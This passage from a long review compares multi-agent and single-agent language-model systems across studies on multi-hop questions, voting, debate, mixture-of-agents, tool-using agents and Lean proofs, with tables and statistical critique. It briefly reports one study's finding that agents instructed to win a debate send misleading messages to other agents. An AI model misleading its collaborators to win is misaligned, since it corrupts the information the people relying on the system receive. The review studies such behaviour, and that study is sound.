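If the two systems were equally good, a split as uneven as 124 to 72 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. But the group solved some questions that the single agent missed. Always picking the better of Flash's two answers would have given a score of 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent.

Tran and Kiela attribute the single agent's failures to too little exploration. On the 72 questions that only the Flash group got right, the single agent considered about five people, places or other named things on average, while the group considered nine to ten. The correct answer appeared in the group's reasoning on 42% of these questions and in the single agent's on 12.5%.

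They attribute the group's failures to drift, in which the agents explore widely and lose sight of the question's conditions. This is plausible, but the counts don't establish it. The Flash group considered about ten things whether its answer was right or wrong, so breadth alone doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures. With Qwen3, the group and the single agent considered similar numbers of things.

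The analysis gives only limited support to the idea that groups fail because messages lose information. For 23 of the 124 questions that only the single Flash agent got right, a search found the correct answer in the group's reasoning, even though the group's final answer was wrong. A handoff could still have caused some of the other 101 failures by dropping a fact that a later step needed, which the search can't detect. The search also misses answers. Even when both Flash systems were right, it found the answer in each one's reasoning only about two-thirds of the time.

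### Damaging the reasoning on purpose

Tran and Kiela then tested their prediction that groups become competitive when a single agent can't use its context properly. They had Qwen3 reason about the MuSiQue questions within 1,000 tokens, damaged its reasoning in one of four ways, and let it answer from the damaged version. The four ways were deleting words, replacing words with a mask symbol, replacing tokens with random ones, and inserting irrelevant sentences. The table shows the heaviest damage of each kind.

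| Damage to the reasoning | Single agent | Sequential group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 22.9% |
| 70% deleted | 22.9% | 21.5% |
| 70% masked | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| 70% replaced at random | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| 30 irrelevant sentences added | 25.6% | 23.3% |

When 30% of the text was deleted, masked or replaced, the single agent led in all three cases. The group overtook it when 70% was masked or randomly replaced, as Tran and Kiela had predicted. Its leads were small, about 13 and 29 questions respectively out of 1,175. The lead under random replacement is better supported, because the published confidence intervals for the single agent and the group don't overlap, while under masking they meet at 22.4%.

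The group overtook the single agent because the single agent's accuracy fell while the group's hardly changed. The test's design may explain this, because the program damaged each agent's reasoning but apparently left intact the short results that agents passed to each other, so every handoff gave the group an undamaged starting point. In a real task, an agent confused by its context could pass its mistakes on. Both systems also answered at least a fifth of the questions correctly with 70% of their reasoning missing or corrupted, so some of those answers probably did not depend on the reasoning.

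### Tasks that fill a long context

None of these tests involved a long context. Sanjeev Arora, a computer scientist at Princeton University, objected in May 2026 that 10,000 tokens fit easily into a single call to a model, and that groups matter for tasks that approach a million tokens. His objection is stronger than those figures suggest, because with the standard prompt the single agents used fewer than 1,700 thinking tokens on average, even under the highest cap.

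Arora's objection is consistent with the mathematics. The data processing argument holds for an agent that makes perfect use of its context, whether that context is a thousand tokens or a million. The disagreement is about how far real models fall short of perfect use, and Tran and Kiela themselves say that groups can become competitive once a single agent uses its context poorly enough.

Arora had already co-authored *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues, 2025), in which a model writes several drafts in parallel, condenses them into a short workspace and starts the next round from there. The total number of tokens can grow while each context stays short. Condensing the drafts may lose information, but the model may reason better from a short text than from a long one.

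Anchan and Sen quantify this trade-off. A single agent's steps become less reliable as its context grows, which they call an "attention tax." A group incurs a "handoff tax" whenever one agent continues from another's summary. Splitting the work is worthwhile when the attention tax it avoids exceeds the handoff tax it adds.

Their illustration is an agent that checks a ledger, one transaction per step. The instructions take 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400 and a summary takes 300. The chance that a step succeeds with c tokens in the context is e^−(0.002 + 0.000005c), so the risk of failure rises from about 1% at the first transaction to 19% at the hundredth. Each handoff carries a further 2% risk. The whole task succeeds only if every step and handoff does. With these values, a single agent and a chain of agents that each check five transactions have the following chances of success:

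| Transactions | Single agent | Agents with five transactions each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% |

If each handoff failed about 10% of the time instead of 2%, the single agent would do slightly better at 20 transactions, 57% against 56%. Twenty transactions fill only 9,000 tokens, so in this example splitting helps long before the context reaches a million tokens. But Anchan and Sen chose values that seemed plausible rather than measuring them.

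They also tested the idea on a real ledger task with one model. From runs with a single agent and runs with a handoff, they measured how quickly accuracy fell and how much a handoff lowered it. They then predicted that a group of agents taking five steps each would start to outperform a single agent at 10 steps. The group outperformed the single agent at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. They tested nothing shorter than 20 steps, so the results support the prediction for longer tasks but don't show where the group's advantage begins.

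That point will differ between models. Anchan and Sen cite a test by Modarressi and colleagues in which 11 of 13 models fell below half their short-context score at 32,000 tokens, but those were older models such as GPT-4o. In Anchan and Sen's calculation, a model whose accuracy did not fall as its context grew would gain nothing from splitting a task, however long.

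## Voting, debate and mixing answers at equal compute

In Tran and Kiela's tests, the groups that came closest to the single agent had several agents each work on the whole question. Researchers have mostly studied three ways of combining the agents' answers: voting, debate and mixture-of-agents. These methods differ in how much of each other's work the agents read.

### The three procedures

Voting, or self-consistency, is the simplest: as described earlier, the model answers the question many times from scratch, and the most common answer wins.

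Debate begins in the same way but lets the agents revise.

1. Each of n agents answers the question on its own.
2. Each agent reads the others' latest answers, with their reasoning, and writes an updated answer.
3. The agents repeat the second step for a set number of rounds, and a vote on their last answers decides.

If the first answers count as round one, a debate with n agents and R rounds takes n × R answers.

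Mixture-of-agents replaces the vote with a written synthesis.

1. In the first layer, n proposers answer the question on their own. They can be different models or copies of one model.
2. In each middle layer, n proposers read all the answers from the layer before, and each writes a new answer that combines them.
3. In the last layer, a single aggregator reads the latest n answers and writes the final one.

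With n proposers and l layers, this takes n(l − 1) + 1 answers, or 16 for five proposers and four layers. Each proposer receives only the previous layer's answers, so its context stays about the same length as layers are added, whereas a debater's context grows with every round. An aggregator can also choose an answer that only one proposer gave, which a vote would discard.

### What a vote gains

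Suppose a question has two possible answers, and five voters each have a 60% chance of being right, independently of one another. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68

The vote raises accuracy from 60% to 68%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 32%, so the vote lowers accuracy.

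With more than two options, the right answer can win a vote even if each voter picks it less than half the time. For example, if each voter has a 40% chance of picking the right answer and a 20% chance of picking each of three wrong ones, five voters get the question right about 51% of the time, with ties broken at random. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove that the chance of success approaches 100% as voters are added, provided the right answer is the single most likely one. The original work on self-consistency reported a gain of 17.9 percentage points from voting on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, according to *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026).

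The calculation assumes that the voters' errors are independent, but copies of one model tend to find the same questions hard, so when one copy is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too. The table shows four models that each answer two-choice questions correctly 60% of the time on average.

| How often the model is right | One answer | Five votes | Very many votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time on every question | 60% | 68% | 100% |
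| 80% on half the questions, 40% on the other half | 60% | 63% | 50% |
| 90% on half the questions, 30% on the other half | 60% | 58% | 50% |
| Always on 60% of the questions, never on the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In the second row, a vote among five answers is slightly more accurate than a single answer, but a vote among a thousand would be less accurate, because the wrong answer is more likely to win a larger vote on the harder half of the questions.

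### Different words, similar ideas

Adding agents does not necessarily produce more varied ideas. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) compared systems of one, three, five and ten agents over many rounds of exchange. Larger groups used a wider range of words but did not consistently express a wider range of meanings. The ten-agent results come from only six runs of 30 rounds because of their cost.

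*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) traces part of the problem to the individual models. It compared the quality of ideas that current models produce under identical settings, and how much those ideas differ in meaning. Alignment, the training that makes models follow instructions and avoid harmful output, narrowed the range of ideas without a matching gain in quality. Models with a wider range still produced good ideas on average, though less predictably. The paper concludes that a group's main difficulty is preserving the diversity that a single model's samples already have.

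*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) reports a more favourable result, with teams of agents outperforming both single agents and human teams on six open-ended problems. The large effect it reports, 1.5 standard deviations, is the difference between agent teams and human teams, so it does not measure how much agent teams improve on single agents.

### Debate against simpler baselines

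*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) made debate popular. On six tasks, including choosing chess moves, debate outperformed both a single step-by-step answer (chain of thought) and an agent that reflected on its own answer. But three agents debating for two rounds write six answers, so the gain over one answer could come from the extra attempts.

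Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, compared debate with voting using GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. Debate with three agents and two rounds did slightly better than a vote among three answers, but significantly worse than a vote among as many answers as the debate produced. They concluded that the agents gained from pooling several attempts and showed no sign of correcting each other.

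*Should we be going MAD?* (Smit et al., 2023) compared several kinds of debate with voting and other methods on medical and general questions. Debate did not reliably beat the simpler methods, and its cost depended heavily on the design. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, a four-agent debate and a debate between an "angel" and a "devil" both scored about 72%, but the four-agent debate cost more than twice as much.

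Many later studies used a similar design. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, found that most of them let every agent read every other agent's full message and then decided by vote. Researchers had adopted this pattern by convention, without systematically comparing it with alternatives.

### Why reading other answers may not help

Choi and colleagues separated the effects of debate and voting by taking a vote on the agents' answers before any debate. The table gives average accuracy on seven question sets, with five agents in each vote and debate.

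| Method | Answers written | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the first answers | 5 | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 15 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 30 | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting on the first answers scored highest with both models and used a third as many answers as the shortest debate. With Qwen, however, the vote's entire lead came from simple arithmetic, where it scored 99% and the two-round debate scored 76%. On the other six sets, the vote averaged 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. With Llama, the vote still led on those six sets, with 69.7% against 67.2%.

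The paper also offers a mathematical explanation, which treats an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. Suppose an agent has six counts for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads five answers, its own and those of four agents with the same belief, and adds each to its counts. On average three of the five are right, which gives nine counts out of 15, or 60% again. In a single debate, the agent's belief in the right answer may rise to 73% if all five answers are right or fall to 40% if all are wrong, but these changes average out over many debates. This makes the belief a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value.

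In this model the agents also influence each other, so their answers become more alike. The final vote therefore rests on less independent evidence than a vote on the first answers.

The agents in the model count answers without weighing the reasons for them. An agent that can tell a sound argument from a faulty one should move more toward right answers than toward wrong ones, which would raise its average accuracy. Choi and colleagues did improve debate by giving correct answers more influence.

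The instructions given to debating agents can also make their messages less useful. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* that agents told to win a debate send misleading messages, while agents told to reach consensus drop informative disagreements too early. Their alternative, in which agents are told to collaborate by sending truthful and informative messages, outperformed earlier forms of debate on tasks such as finding errors.

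### A test with 23 models

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran the broadest of these comparisons in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, testing 23 open models from eleven families. The main experiment compared a three-round debate among three agents with a baseline vote among nine separate answers from the same model. The table shows average accuracy over the 23 models, with 100 questions per task.

| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote among nine |
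|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic questions (MMLU) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beat a single answer on three of the four tasks, but it never clearly beat voting, and it did worse than voting on common-sense questions. The comparison favored debate. Both methods generated about the same number of tokens, but the debaters also read each other's answers, so debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long.

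Debate at first appeared to do worse, by 1.8 points on average, because some transcripts grew too long for the context window and the software truncated them without giving an error. The deficit disappeared after Ferreira and colleagues fixed this fault. Earlier studies that ran long debates on small models may have the same fault.

The agents corrected some mistakes. Debate overturned 64% of the wrong first-round majorities in teams of different models, compared with 43% in teams of identical models. Agents that only copied the majority could not have done this, so the pure counting model is incomplete. But nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% after one round to 87.2% after two, then stayed flat through the fifth.

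Mixing models should also make errors less correlated, which should help voting as much as debate. Ferreira and colleagues compared debate in 80 teams of three different models with votes among nine answers from the same three models. Voting scored 89.4% and debate 88.4%. Giving the agents different personalities did not work as a substitute for using different models. Even a team with three nearly identical personas scored 4 to 7 points lower than plain debate on the three harder tasks.

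*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* found a slight average advantage for debate over voting, with many wins and losses that mostly cancelled out. Together with the near-ties above, this suggests that debate and a vote given ample compute differ little on average, and that which one does better depends on the task.

### Mixture-of-agents at up to twenty times the basic budget

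Wunderlich and colleagues found better results for groups than the debate studies above did, especially with mixture-of-agents, which those studies did not test. They tried 34 configurations in more than 100 evaluations, using the 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The main test used the larger model on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. They measured compute by the estimated machine time described earlier, with budgets up to about 20 times that of one chain of thought.

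| Method | Best configuration | Answers written | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | One answer | 1 | 64.3% |
| Self-consistency | 10 samples | 10 | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 8 | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 proposers, 4 layers | 16 | 71.4% |

The largest mixture used more compute than the ten-sample vote, but voting had stopped improving at about ten samples. A much smaller mixture of three proposers and one aggregator, which writes only four answers in total, also beat the ten-sample vote, scoring 70.1%. The aggregator seems to have gotten more from three answers than a vote could from ten.

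Measuring compute in machine time favours methods that read a lot. Suppose the question and every answer are 500 tokens long. The mixture with five proposers and four layers then writes 8,000 tokens and reads 35,500, while each sample in a vote writes 500 and reads 500. At the rates in the study, the mixture takes as much machine time as 20 samples but processes as many tokens as 43 samples. Matching the methods on total tokens would therefore give voting about twice as many samples. Since voting had already levelled off, the extra samples would probably not have closed the gap.

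The size of the advantage is less certain. With 1,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of about three points, which is more than debate's 1.3-point lead over voting and about the same as mixture-of-agents' 2.7-point lead. All methods answered the same questions, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than these margins suggest. But choosing the best of several configurations after seeing the scores tends to overstate the winner's advantage, and the two group methods had more settings to vary. The consistent pattern across neighbouring configurations is stronger evidence for mixture-of-agents than its score of 71.4%.

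### How many proposers and how many layers

Wunderlich and colleagues derive from these results the rule that mixture-of-agents is most efficient when parallel generations outnumber sequential aggregations. In their experiments, the best number of proposers was one more than the number of layers. On MMLU-Pro, the configurations with three proposers and two layers, four and three, and five and four were all Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other configuration tested was more accurate for the same compute or less. Two of the three were Pareto-optimal in each of two repeat experiments, one on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, and the other with the smaller model.

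For debate, they likewise recommend adding agents before adding rounds. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose up to four agents and then fell. The best debates always had two rounds, which fits the finding that most of the benefit comes from the first exchange. They recommend a plain vote when the budget is below about three times that of a single chain of thought. Mixture-of-agents achieved most of its gain by about five times the basic budget.

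The gains were larger on harder questions. The researchers first had the model answer every question 20 times, and counted a question as hard if it was right less than a quarter of the time. At 15 to 20 times the basic budget, average accuracy over all the methods rose from 94.4% to 96.6% on easy questions and from 8.4% to 17.4% on hard ones. Voting may have helped on hard questions because MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so the wrong answers can be scattered enough for an uncommon right answer to win. With only two options, voting would lower accuracy on such questions. An aggregator may also recognise a right answer that few proposers gave. The average over all methods does not separate these two explanations.

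Aggregators have limits, as the experiments with two model sizes show. All the mixtures in this table had five proposers and four layers.

| Proposers | Aggregator | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 70B | 70B | 71.4% |
| 70B | 8B | 69.6% |
| 8B | 70B | 52.9% |
| 8B | 8B | 51.2% |

The large model scored 64.3% alone but only 52.9% when it aggregated the small models' answers. No method brought the small model to 53% when it worked alone or with its own copies, but it reached 69.6% when it aggregated good proposals. The quality of the proposals therefore mattered far more than the quality of the final aggregation step. Adding weak agents to a strong group can also waste compute. Three large and two small proposers in four layers scored 67.5%, less than three large proposers alone in two layers.

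### Why one agent can still win on multi-hop questions

A mixture-of-agents beating a ten-sample vote on MMLU-Pro is compatible with Tran and Kiela's finding that a single agent usually beats a group on questions that link several facts, because the groups worked differently. Tran and Kiela's sequential group relied on every handoff. In a mixture-of-agents, several proposers each answer the whole question and the aggregator receives their reasoning as well as their conclusions, so less depends on any one message.

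The tasks also reward different abilities. A multiple-choice question lists the right answer, so an aggregator only has to recognise it. On a MuSiQue question, the agents have to produce the answer, and if they all fail to recall the same linked fact, combining their answers is unlikely to supply it.

The single-agent baselines differ even more. Tran and Kiela used models trained to reason at length, while Wunderlich and colleagues used Llama 3.1, which has no such training. When Llama used more compute to revise its own reasoning, it scored lower than with a single chain of thought. Their strongest single-model baseline was therefore a vote over separate attempts, in which no attempt can build on a good idea from another.

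The budgets are also hard to compare because one study counts thinking tokens and the other counts machine time. It is unclear whether mixture-of-agents would keep its lead against a reasoning model that can use the same machine time in one long run. Wunderlich and colleagues tested no reasoning models and list them as future work.

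## When coordination helps in tasks that use tools

A model can answer the questions in the voting and debate studies from the prompt alone. In much of the work people give to agents, the agent has to search, run code or change files, and each result affects what it should do next. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran a large controlled comparison of groups and single agents on such work. They posted it as a preprint in December 2025, revised it in April 2026 and published it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. Several of the main claims changed between versions.

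### The design

A configuration is one model in one arrangement on one benchmark. The first version of the study had 180 configurations, which combined nine models, four benchmarks and five arrangements (the single agent and the four kinds of group described earlier). The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The revised version has 260 configurations because Kim and colleagues added two benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix real bugs in software projects, and Terminal-Bench, in which they carry out tasks on a computer's command line.

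All systems had the same task prompts and tools. The groups usually had three agents, plus a manager in the centralized and hybrid arrangements. Kim and colleagues report giving every system the same total reasoning budget, an average of 4,800 tokens per trial.

### Large gains on one benchmark and large losses on another

The table shows average success rates on the four original benchmarks. The percentages in brackets are changes relative to the single agent, so a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% counts as 81%.

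| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Answer an analyst's questions about companies | 34.9% | Centralized, 63.1% (+81%) | Independent (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Find information spread over several websites | 31.8% | Decentralized, 34.7% (+9%) | Independent (−35%) |
| WorkBench | Do office tasks with email, calendars and databases | 62.9% | Decentralized, 66.4% (+6%) | Independent (−11%) |
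| PlanCraft | Craft objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70%) |

The April revision keeps the two extremes, apart from rounding the largest gain to 80.8% instead of 80.9%.

Agents can often split a financial question into parts and work on them at the same time. One agent can study a company's revenue while another looks at its costs and a third compares it with competitors. Crafting doesn't divide this way, because every action changes the materials left for the next one. To make a wooden pickaxe, an agent has to turn logs into planks and some of the planks into sticks. If it makes too many sticks, it won't have enough planks left for the pickaxe. An agent that doesn't know what has already been used will plan with materials that are gone.

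Kim and colleagues also gave each benchmark a complexity score between 0 and 1. Groups did very well on Finance-Agent and very badly on PlanCraft, although the two benchmarks had almost the same score (0.407 and 0.419). Kim and colleagues concluded that whether a task can be divided matters more than how complex it is. That seems right, but the scores add little support because, according to the revised appendix, the researchers based them partly on how much performance groups had lost on each benchmark.

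### Overhead, efficiency and redundancy

Averaged over the four original benchmarks, the gains and losses nearly cancel out for every kind of group except the independent one. But the groups took many more turns.

| | Single | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Turns per task | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
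| Efficiency | 0.466 | 0.234 | 0.132 | 0.120 | 0.074 |
| Redundancy | none | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Error amplification | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

Let T be the number of turns a group takes, T₁ the number the single agent takes, and S the group's success rate. Then:

coordination overhead = (T − T₁) / T₁ × 100%

efficiency = S / (T / T₁)

For the centralized group, the overhead is (27.7 − 7.2) / 7.2, or 285%. The group took 3.85 times as many turns as the single agent, so its efficiency is 0.463 / 3.85 = 0.12. The single agent's efficiency is its success rate, 0.466. The same calculation reproduces the overheads given earlier for the other groups, which confirms that the measure counts turns. A group that takes many short turns will therefore look inefficient even if it uses no more tokens than the single agent.

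Redundancy measures how similar the agents' outputs are. It is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of every pair of outputs, where an embedding is a list of numbers that represents an output's meaning. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Runs with a redundancy above 0.50 were slightly less successful, but the correlation was only −0.136, so redundancy accounts for about 2% of the variation in success.

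### How equal the budgets were

Kim and colleagues describe how they matched compute in ways that are hard to reconcile. In one passage they report matching total reasoning tokens. In another they report matching the maximum number of steps and say the single agent got proportionally more. But the settings in the revised appendix allow the single agent at most 10 steps. Three decentralized agents get three steps each per round for three rounds, or 27 in total, and the three workers in a centralized group can take up to 45 in total over five rounds.

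The reported token efficiency also suggests that the budgets were unequal. The single agent and the centralized group had almost the same success rate, so with equal token use they would have had almost the same success per token. The reported success per 1,000 tokens was 67.7 for the single agent and 21.5 for the centralized group, which implies that the centralized group used about three times as many tokens. The hybrid group's figure of 13.6 implies that it used nearly five times as many tokens as the single agent. One possible explanation is that the budget covered only reasoning, while the efficiency figures also include the text the agents read.

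If the groups did have more compute, their losses on PlanCraft are more convincing, but their gains on Finance-Agent are harder to interpret. A financial question may take a dozen searches, and a single agent with 10 steps could run out before it has found everything. Comparing the centralized group with a single agent that has 45 steps would be fairer, and might shrink the 81% gain.

### The 45% threshold

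The best-known result of the study is what Kim and colleagues call capability saturation: once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks in a benchmark, additional agents are unlikely to help. They derived the figure from a regression, an equation fitted to all the configurations that predicts a system's success rate from the model, the task and the way the group works. Two of its terms determine the threshold:

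0.063 × log(1 + n) − 0.408 × P × log(1 + n)

Here n is the number of agents and P is the single agent's success rate. All quantities are standardized, so 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Adding agents raises the predicted success rate when 0.063 − 0.408P is positive, which is when P is below about 0.154. Kim and colleagues convert this threshold to a success rate of roughly 45%.

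The conversion is approximate. A positive standardized value is above the average, and single agents solved 46.6% of tasks on average, so the threshold should be somewhat higher than 46.6%.

Saturation has two plausible causes. When a single agent already solves most tasks, a group has less room to improve, but the overhead of coordination stays the same. And if splitting the work introduces new mistakes, more of them will fall on tasks the single agent would have solved. WorkBench is an exception, because the decentralized group did slightly better even though the single agent solved 63% of the tasks.

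### Where the 94% comes from

Kim and colleagues report that the 45% threshold correctly predicted the effect of coordination in 94% of the configurations on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The scores in the April preprint give the same figure if we compare the single agent with the best of the four groups for each model and benchmark. The rule predicts that the best group will do better than a single agent that scored below 45%, and that no group will do better than one that scored 45% or more. This is correct for 17 of the 18 pairs of model and benchmark. The exception is GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, which solved 65% of the tasks alone and 70% in a decentralized group.

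Comparing the single agent with the best of four groups favours the groups, especially since each score is based on only 20 tasks. If all five systems were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, one of the four groups would score highest about 80% of the time. A prediction that the best group will beat the single agent is therefore likely to be correct even if coordination has no effect.

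Counting every group separately avoids this problem. The table covers the same 18 pairs, with four groups for each.

| Single agent's score | Average, single agent | Average, groups | Groups that did better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | 22.8% | 29.7% | 23 | 6 | 7 |
| 45% or above | 63.9% | 50.3% | 1 | 1 | 34 |

The rule is much better at predicting when a group will hurt performance than when it will help. Above the threshold, 34 of 36 groups did worse than the single agent, by an average of about 14 points. Below it, a randomly chosen group beat the single agent less than two-thirds of the time. On Terminal-Bench, for example, GPT-5 mini solved 30% of tasks alone, 45% in an independent group and 15% in a centralized one.

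Luck probably exaggerates the difference between the two rows. An agent that happens to do well on its 20 tasks is more likely to score above 45%, and it will also look better against the groups. But luck is unlikely to explain a pattern as consistent as 34 out of 36.

### From a universal equation to a selection rule

In the December preprint, Kim and colleagues called their regression "the first universal equation for agentic systems". They were more cautious in the journal article, with good reason, and called the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

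Kim and colleagues' equation predicted success rates less well once they added the two new benchmarks. Its cross-validated R², the share of the variation in success rates that it explains for configurations left out of the fit, fell from 0.513 to 0.373, or to 0.413 with a measure of model ability based on the tasks themselves. The December preprint had also reported an R² of 0.89 for predicting results on an entire benchmark left out of the fit. In the April revision, Kim and colleagues describe such predictions as a challenge and claim only that the equation helps to choose between arrangements within a known domain, where it still correctly predicts the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases.

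Another reason is that the 260 configurations provide only six independent observations of how the number of tools affects groups, because all configurations on a benchmark share its tasks and tools. When Kim and colleagues corrected for this, the p-value for the number of tools rose from below 0.001 to 0.172. A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

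The same correction weakened the December preprint's most prominent finding, that tasks with many tools hurt the performance of groups more than that of single agents. Its p-value rose from 0.002 to 0.205, and the April revision describes the finding as a directional pattern. The December evidence was already questionable, because in a worked example with 16 tools, the preprint's equation gave a larger penalty to the single agent (−2.46) than to the hybrid group (−0.39), contrary to its conclusion.

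The evidence for saturation, the claim that extra agents help less when the single agent is strong, is also weaker than the April preprint suggests. Kim and colleagues support it with a corrected p-value of 0.004, but their list of results gives that value for the single agent's success rate on its own. In the December equation, that term meant only that all systems do better on easier tasks. The term that tests saturation has a corrected p-value of 0.105. The separate count on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench is therefore better evidence for the threshold than the regression that produced it.

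In December, Kim and colleagues reported that a group in which a weaker Claude model managed stronger ones solved 42% of BrowseComp-Plus tasks, while a group made up only of the stronger model solved 32%. Their April revision raises the second figure to 43%, which eliminates the surprising advantage of a weaker manager.

### What error amplification means

In a January 2026 post for Google Research, Kim and colleagues wrote that independent groups amplified errors 17.2 times, while centralized groups kept this to 4.4 times because the manager checked the workers' results. They discussed this under the heading "Architecture as a safety feature". The preprint defines the measure as follows:

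error amplification = group's error rate / single agent's error rate

It calls this ratio a relative probability of failure, but the ratio can't be comparing probabilities of failing a task. The single agent failed 53.4% of tasks and the independent group failed 63.0%, a ratio of about 1.2. Even a group that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1.9.

The April revision calls the measure "trace-level", which suggests that it counts errors in the record of the agents' work, including ones that never affect the answer. The December preprint also reports that groups in which agents check each other made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while independent groups made 4.6% more. A centralized group therefore makes several times as many errors as a single agent on the first measure but fewer on the second. Without a clearer definition, readers can't assume that 17.2 and 4.4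 are the increase in wrong answers a user would see. These figures also don't measure whether agents break rules or act against a user's wishes.

The journal article retains a narrower claim about errors, that the relation between error amplification and success depends on how well the single agent does. This effect has a p-value of 0.030 after the correction for shared benchmarks, but it is not among the three that remained significant when Kim and colleagues separately corrected for having tested 19 hypotheses. The December claim that errors do more damage when there are more tools is not among the effects listed as significant after either correction.

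Single agents failed to use a fact they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases. The rate was 8.3% in centralized groups and 24.1% in independent ones, so a manager that reads all the results seems to catch omissions. More communication also created new problems. In hybrid groups, 12.4% of cases involved a coordination failure, such as a misunderstood message or a conflict over who should do what, compared with 1.8% in centralized groups.

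### Longer tasks and stronger models

An average budget of 4,800 tokens is small for work with tools. If the systems did use equal budgets, the single agent had about 670 tokens per turn and the centralized group about 170, which is barely enough to read a search result and decide what to do next. Larger budgets would leave each agent more tokens for reasoning after it handled its messages, and would also produce longer histories, which can make a single agent less reliable. We therefore can't infer from the study how groups compare with single agents on jobs that take hours.

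The number of agents that a fixed budget can usefully support depends on the model and probably on the size of the budget. Kim and colleagues believe that more than three or four agents would leave each one too little of the budget, but in their own test of group size, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

They also tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, without refitting the equation:

| Model | Single agent | Best group | Hybrid group |
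|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% | 40% |

These results fit the 45% threshold well. GPT-5.2 was right at the threshold and gained little, while the two Gemini models were below it and gained a lot. But the full equation predicted that the hybrid group would be best for all three models, with a score of 56%, and it was never the best. The simple threshold is therefore a better guide than the equation for choosing a system for a newer model.

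Groups may still be useful as models improve, despite what the title of the journal article could suggest, because whether a model passes the 45% threshold depends on the tasks as well as the model. A stronger model may pass 45% on today's benchmark and make a group unnecessary there, but its users will then give it harder work, on which it may again score 30%.

A benchmark score can also hide differences between tasks. If an agent solves 90% of the easy half of a benchmark and 10% of the hard half, its score is 50%. That is above the rule's 45% threshold, so the rule favors a single agent, even though a group might help with the hard half. Removing some of the easy tasks would lower the score below 45% and reverse the recommendation without changing how the agent does on any task. The score also depends on how many steps the single agent may take, so a low limit can make a group look necessary.

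### Programs with proofs

Software verification is another useful test because tasks can be split into precisely defined parts. In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs and mathematical proofs that the programs are correct. Lean, a proof checker, accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so an agent can't pass with an answer that merely looks right.

One study compared two designs for writing a program and its proof using Lean. In the first, a single agent writes both, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. In the second, software breaks the proof into separate statements and gives each to its own agent. An agent that finds its statement can't be proved asks for a change to the program, and the software keeps any finished proofs that still apply.

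The table shows the share of problems solved on Verina, a benchmark of small programming tasks. The single-agent design made up to 16 separate attempts at each problem, with at most 32 turns each. The group could use up to 128 agents with 8 turns each.

| Model | Single agent, 16 attempts | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.3% | 51.9% |
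| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% |

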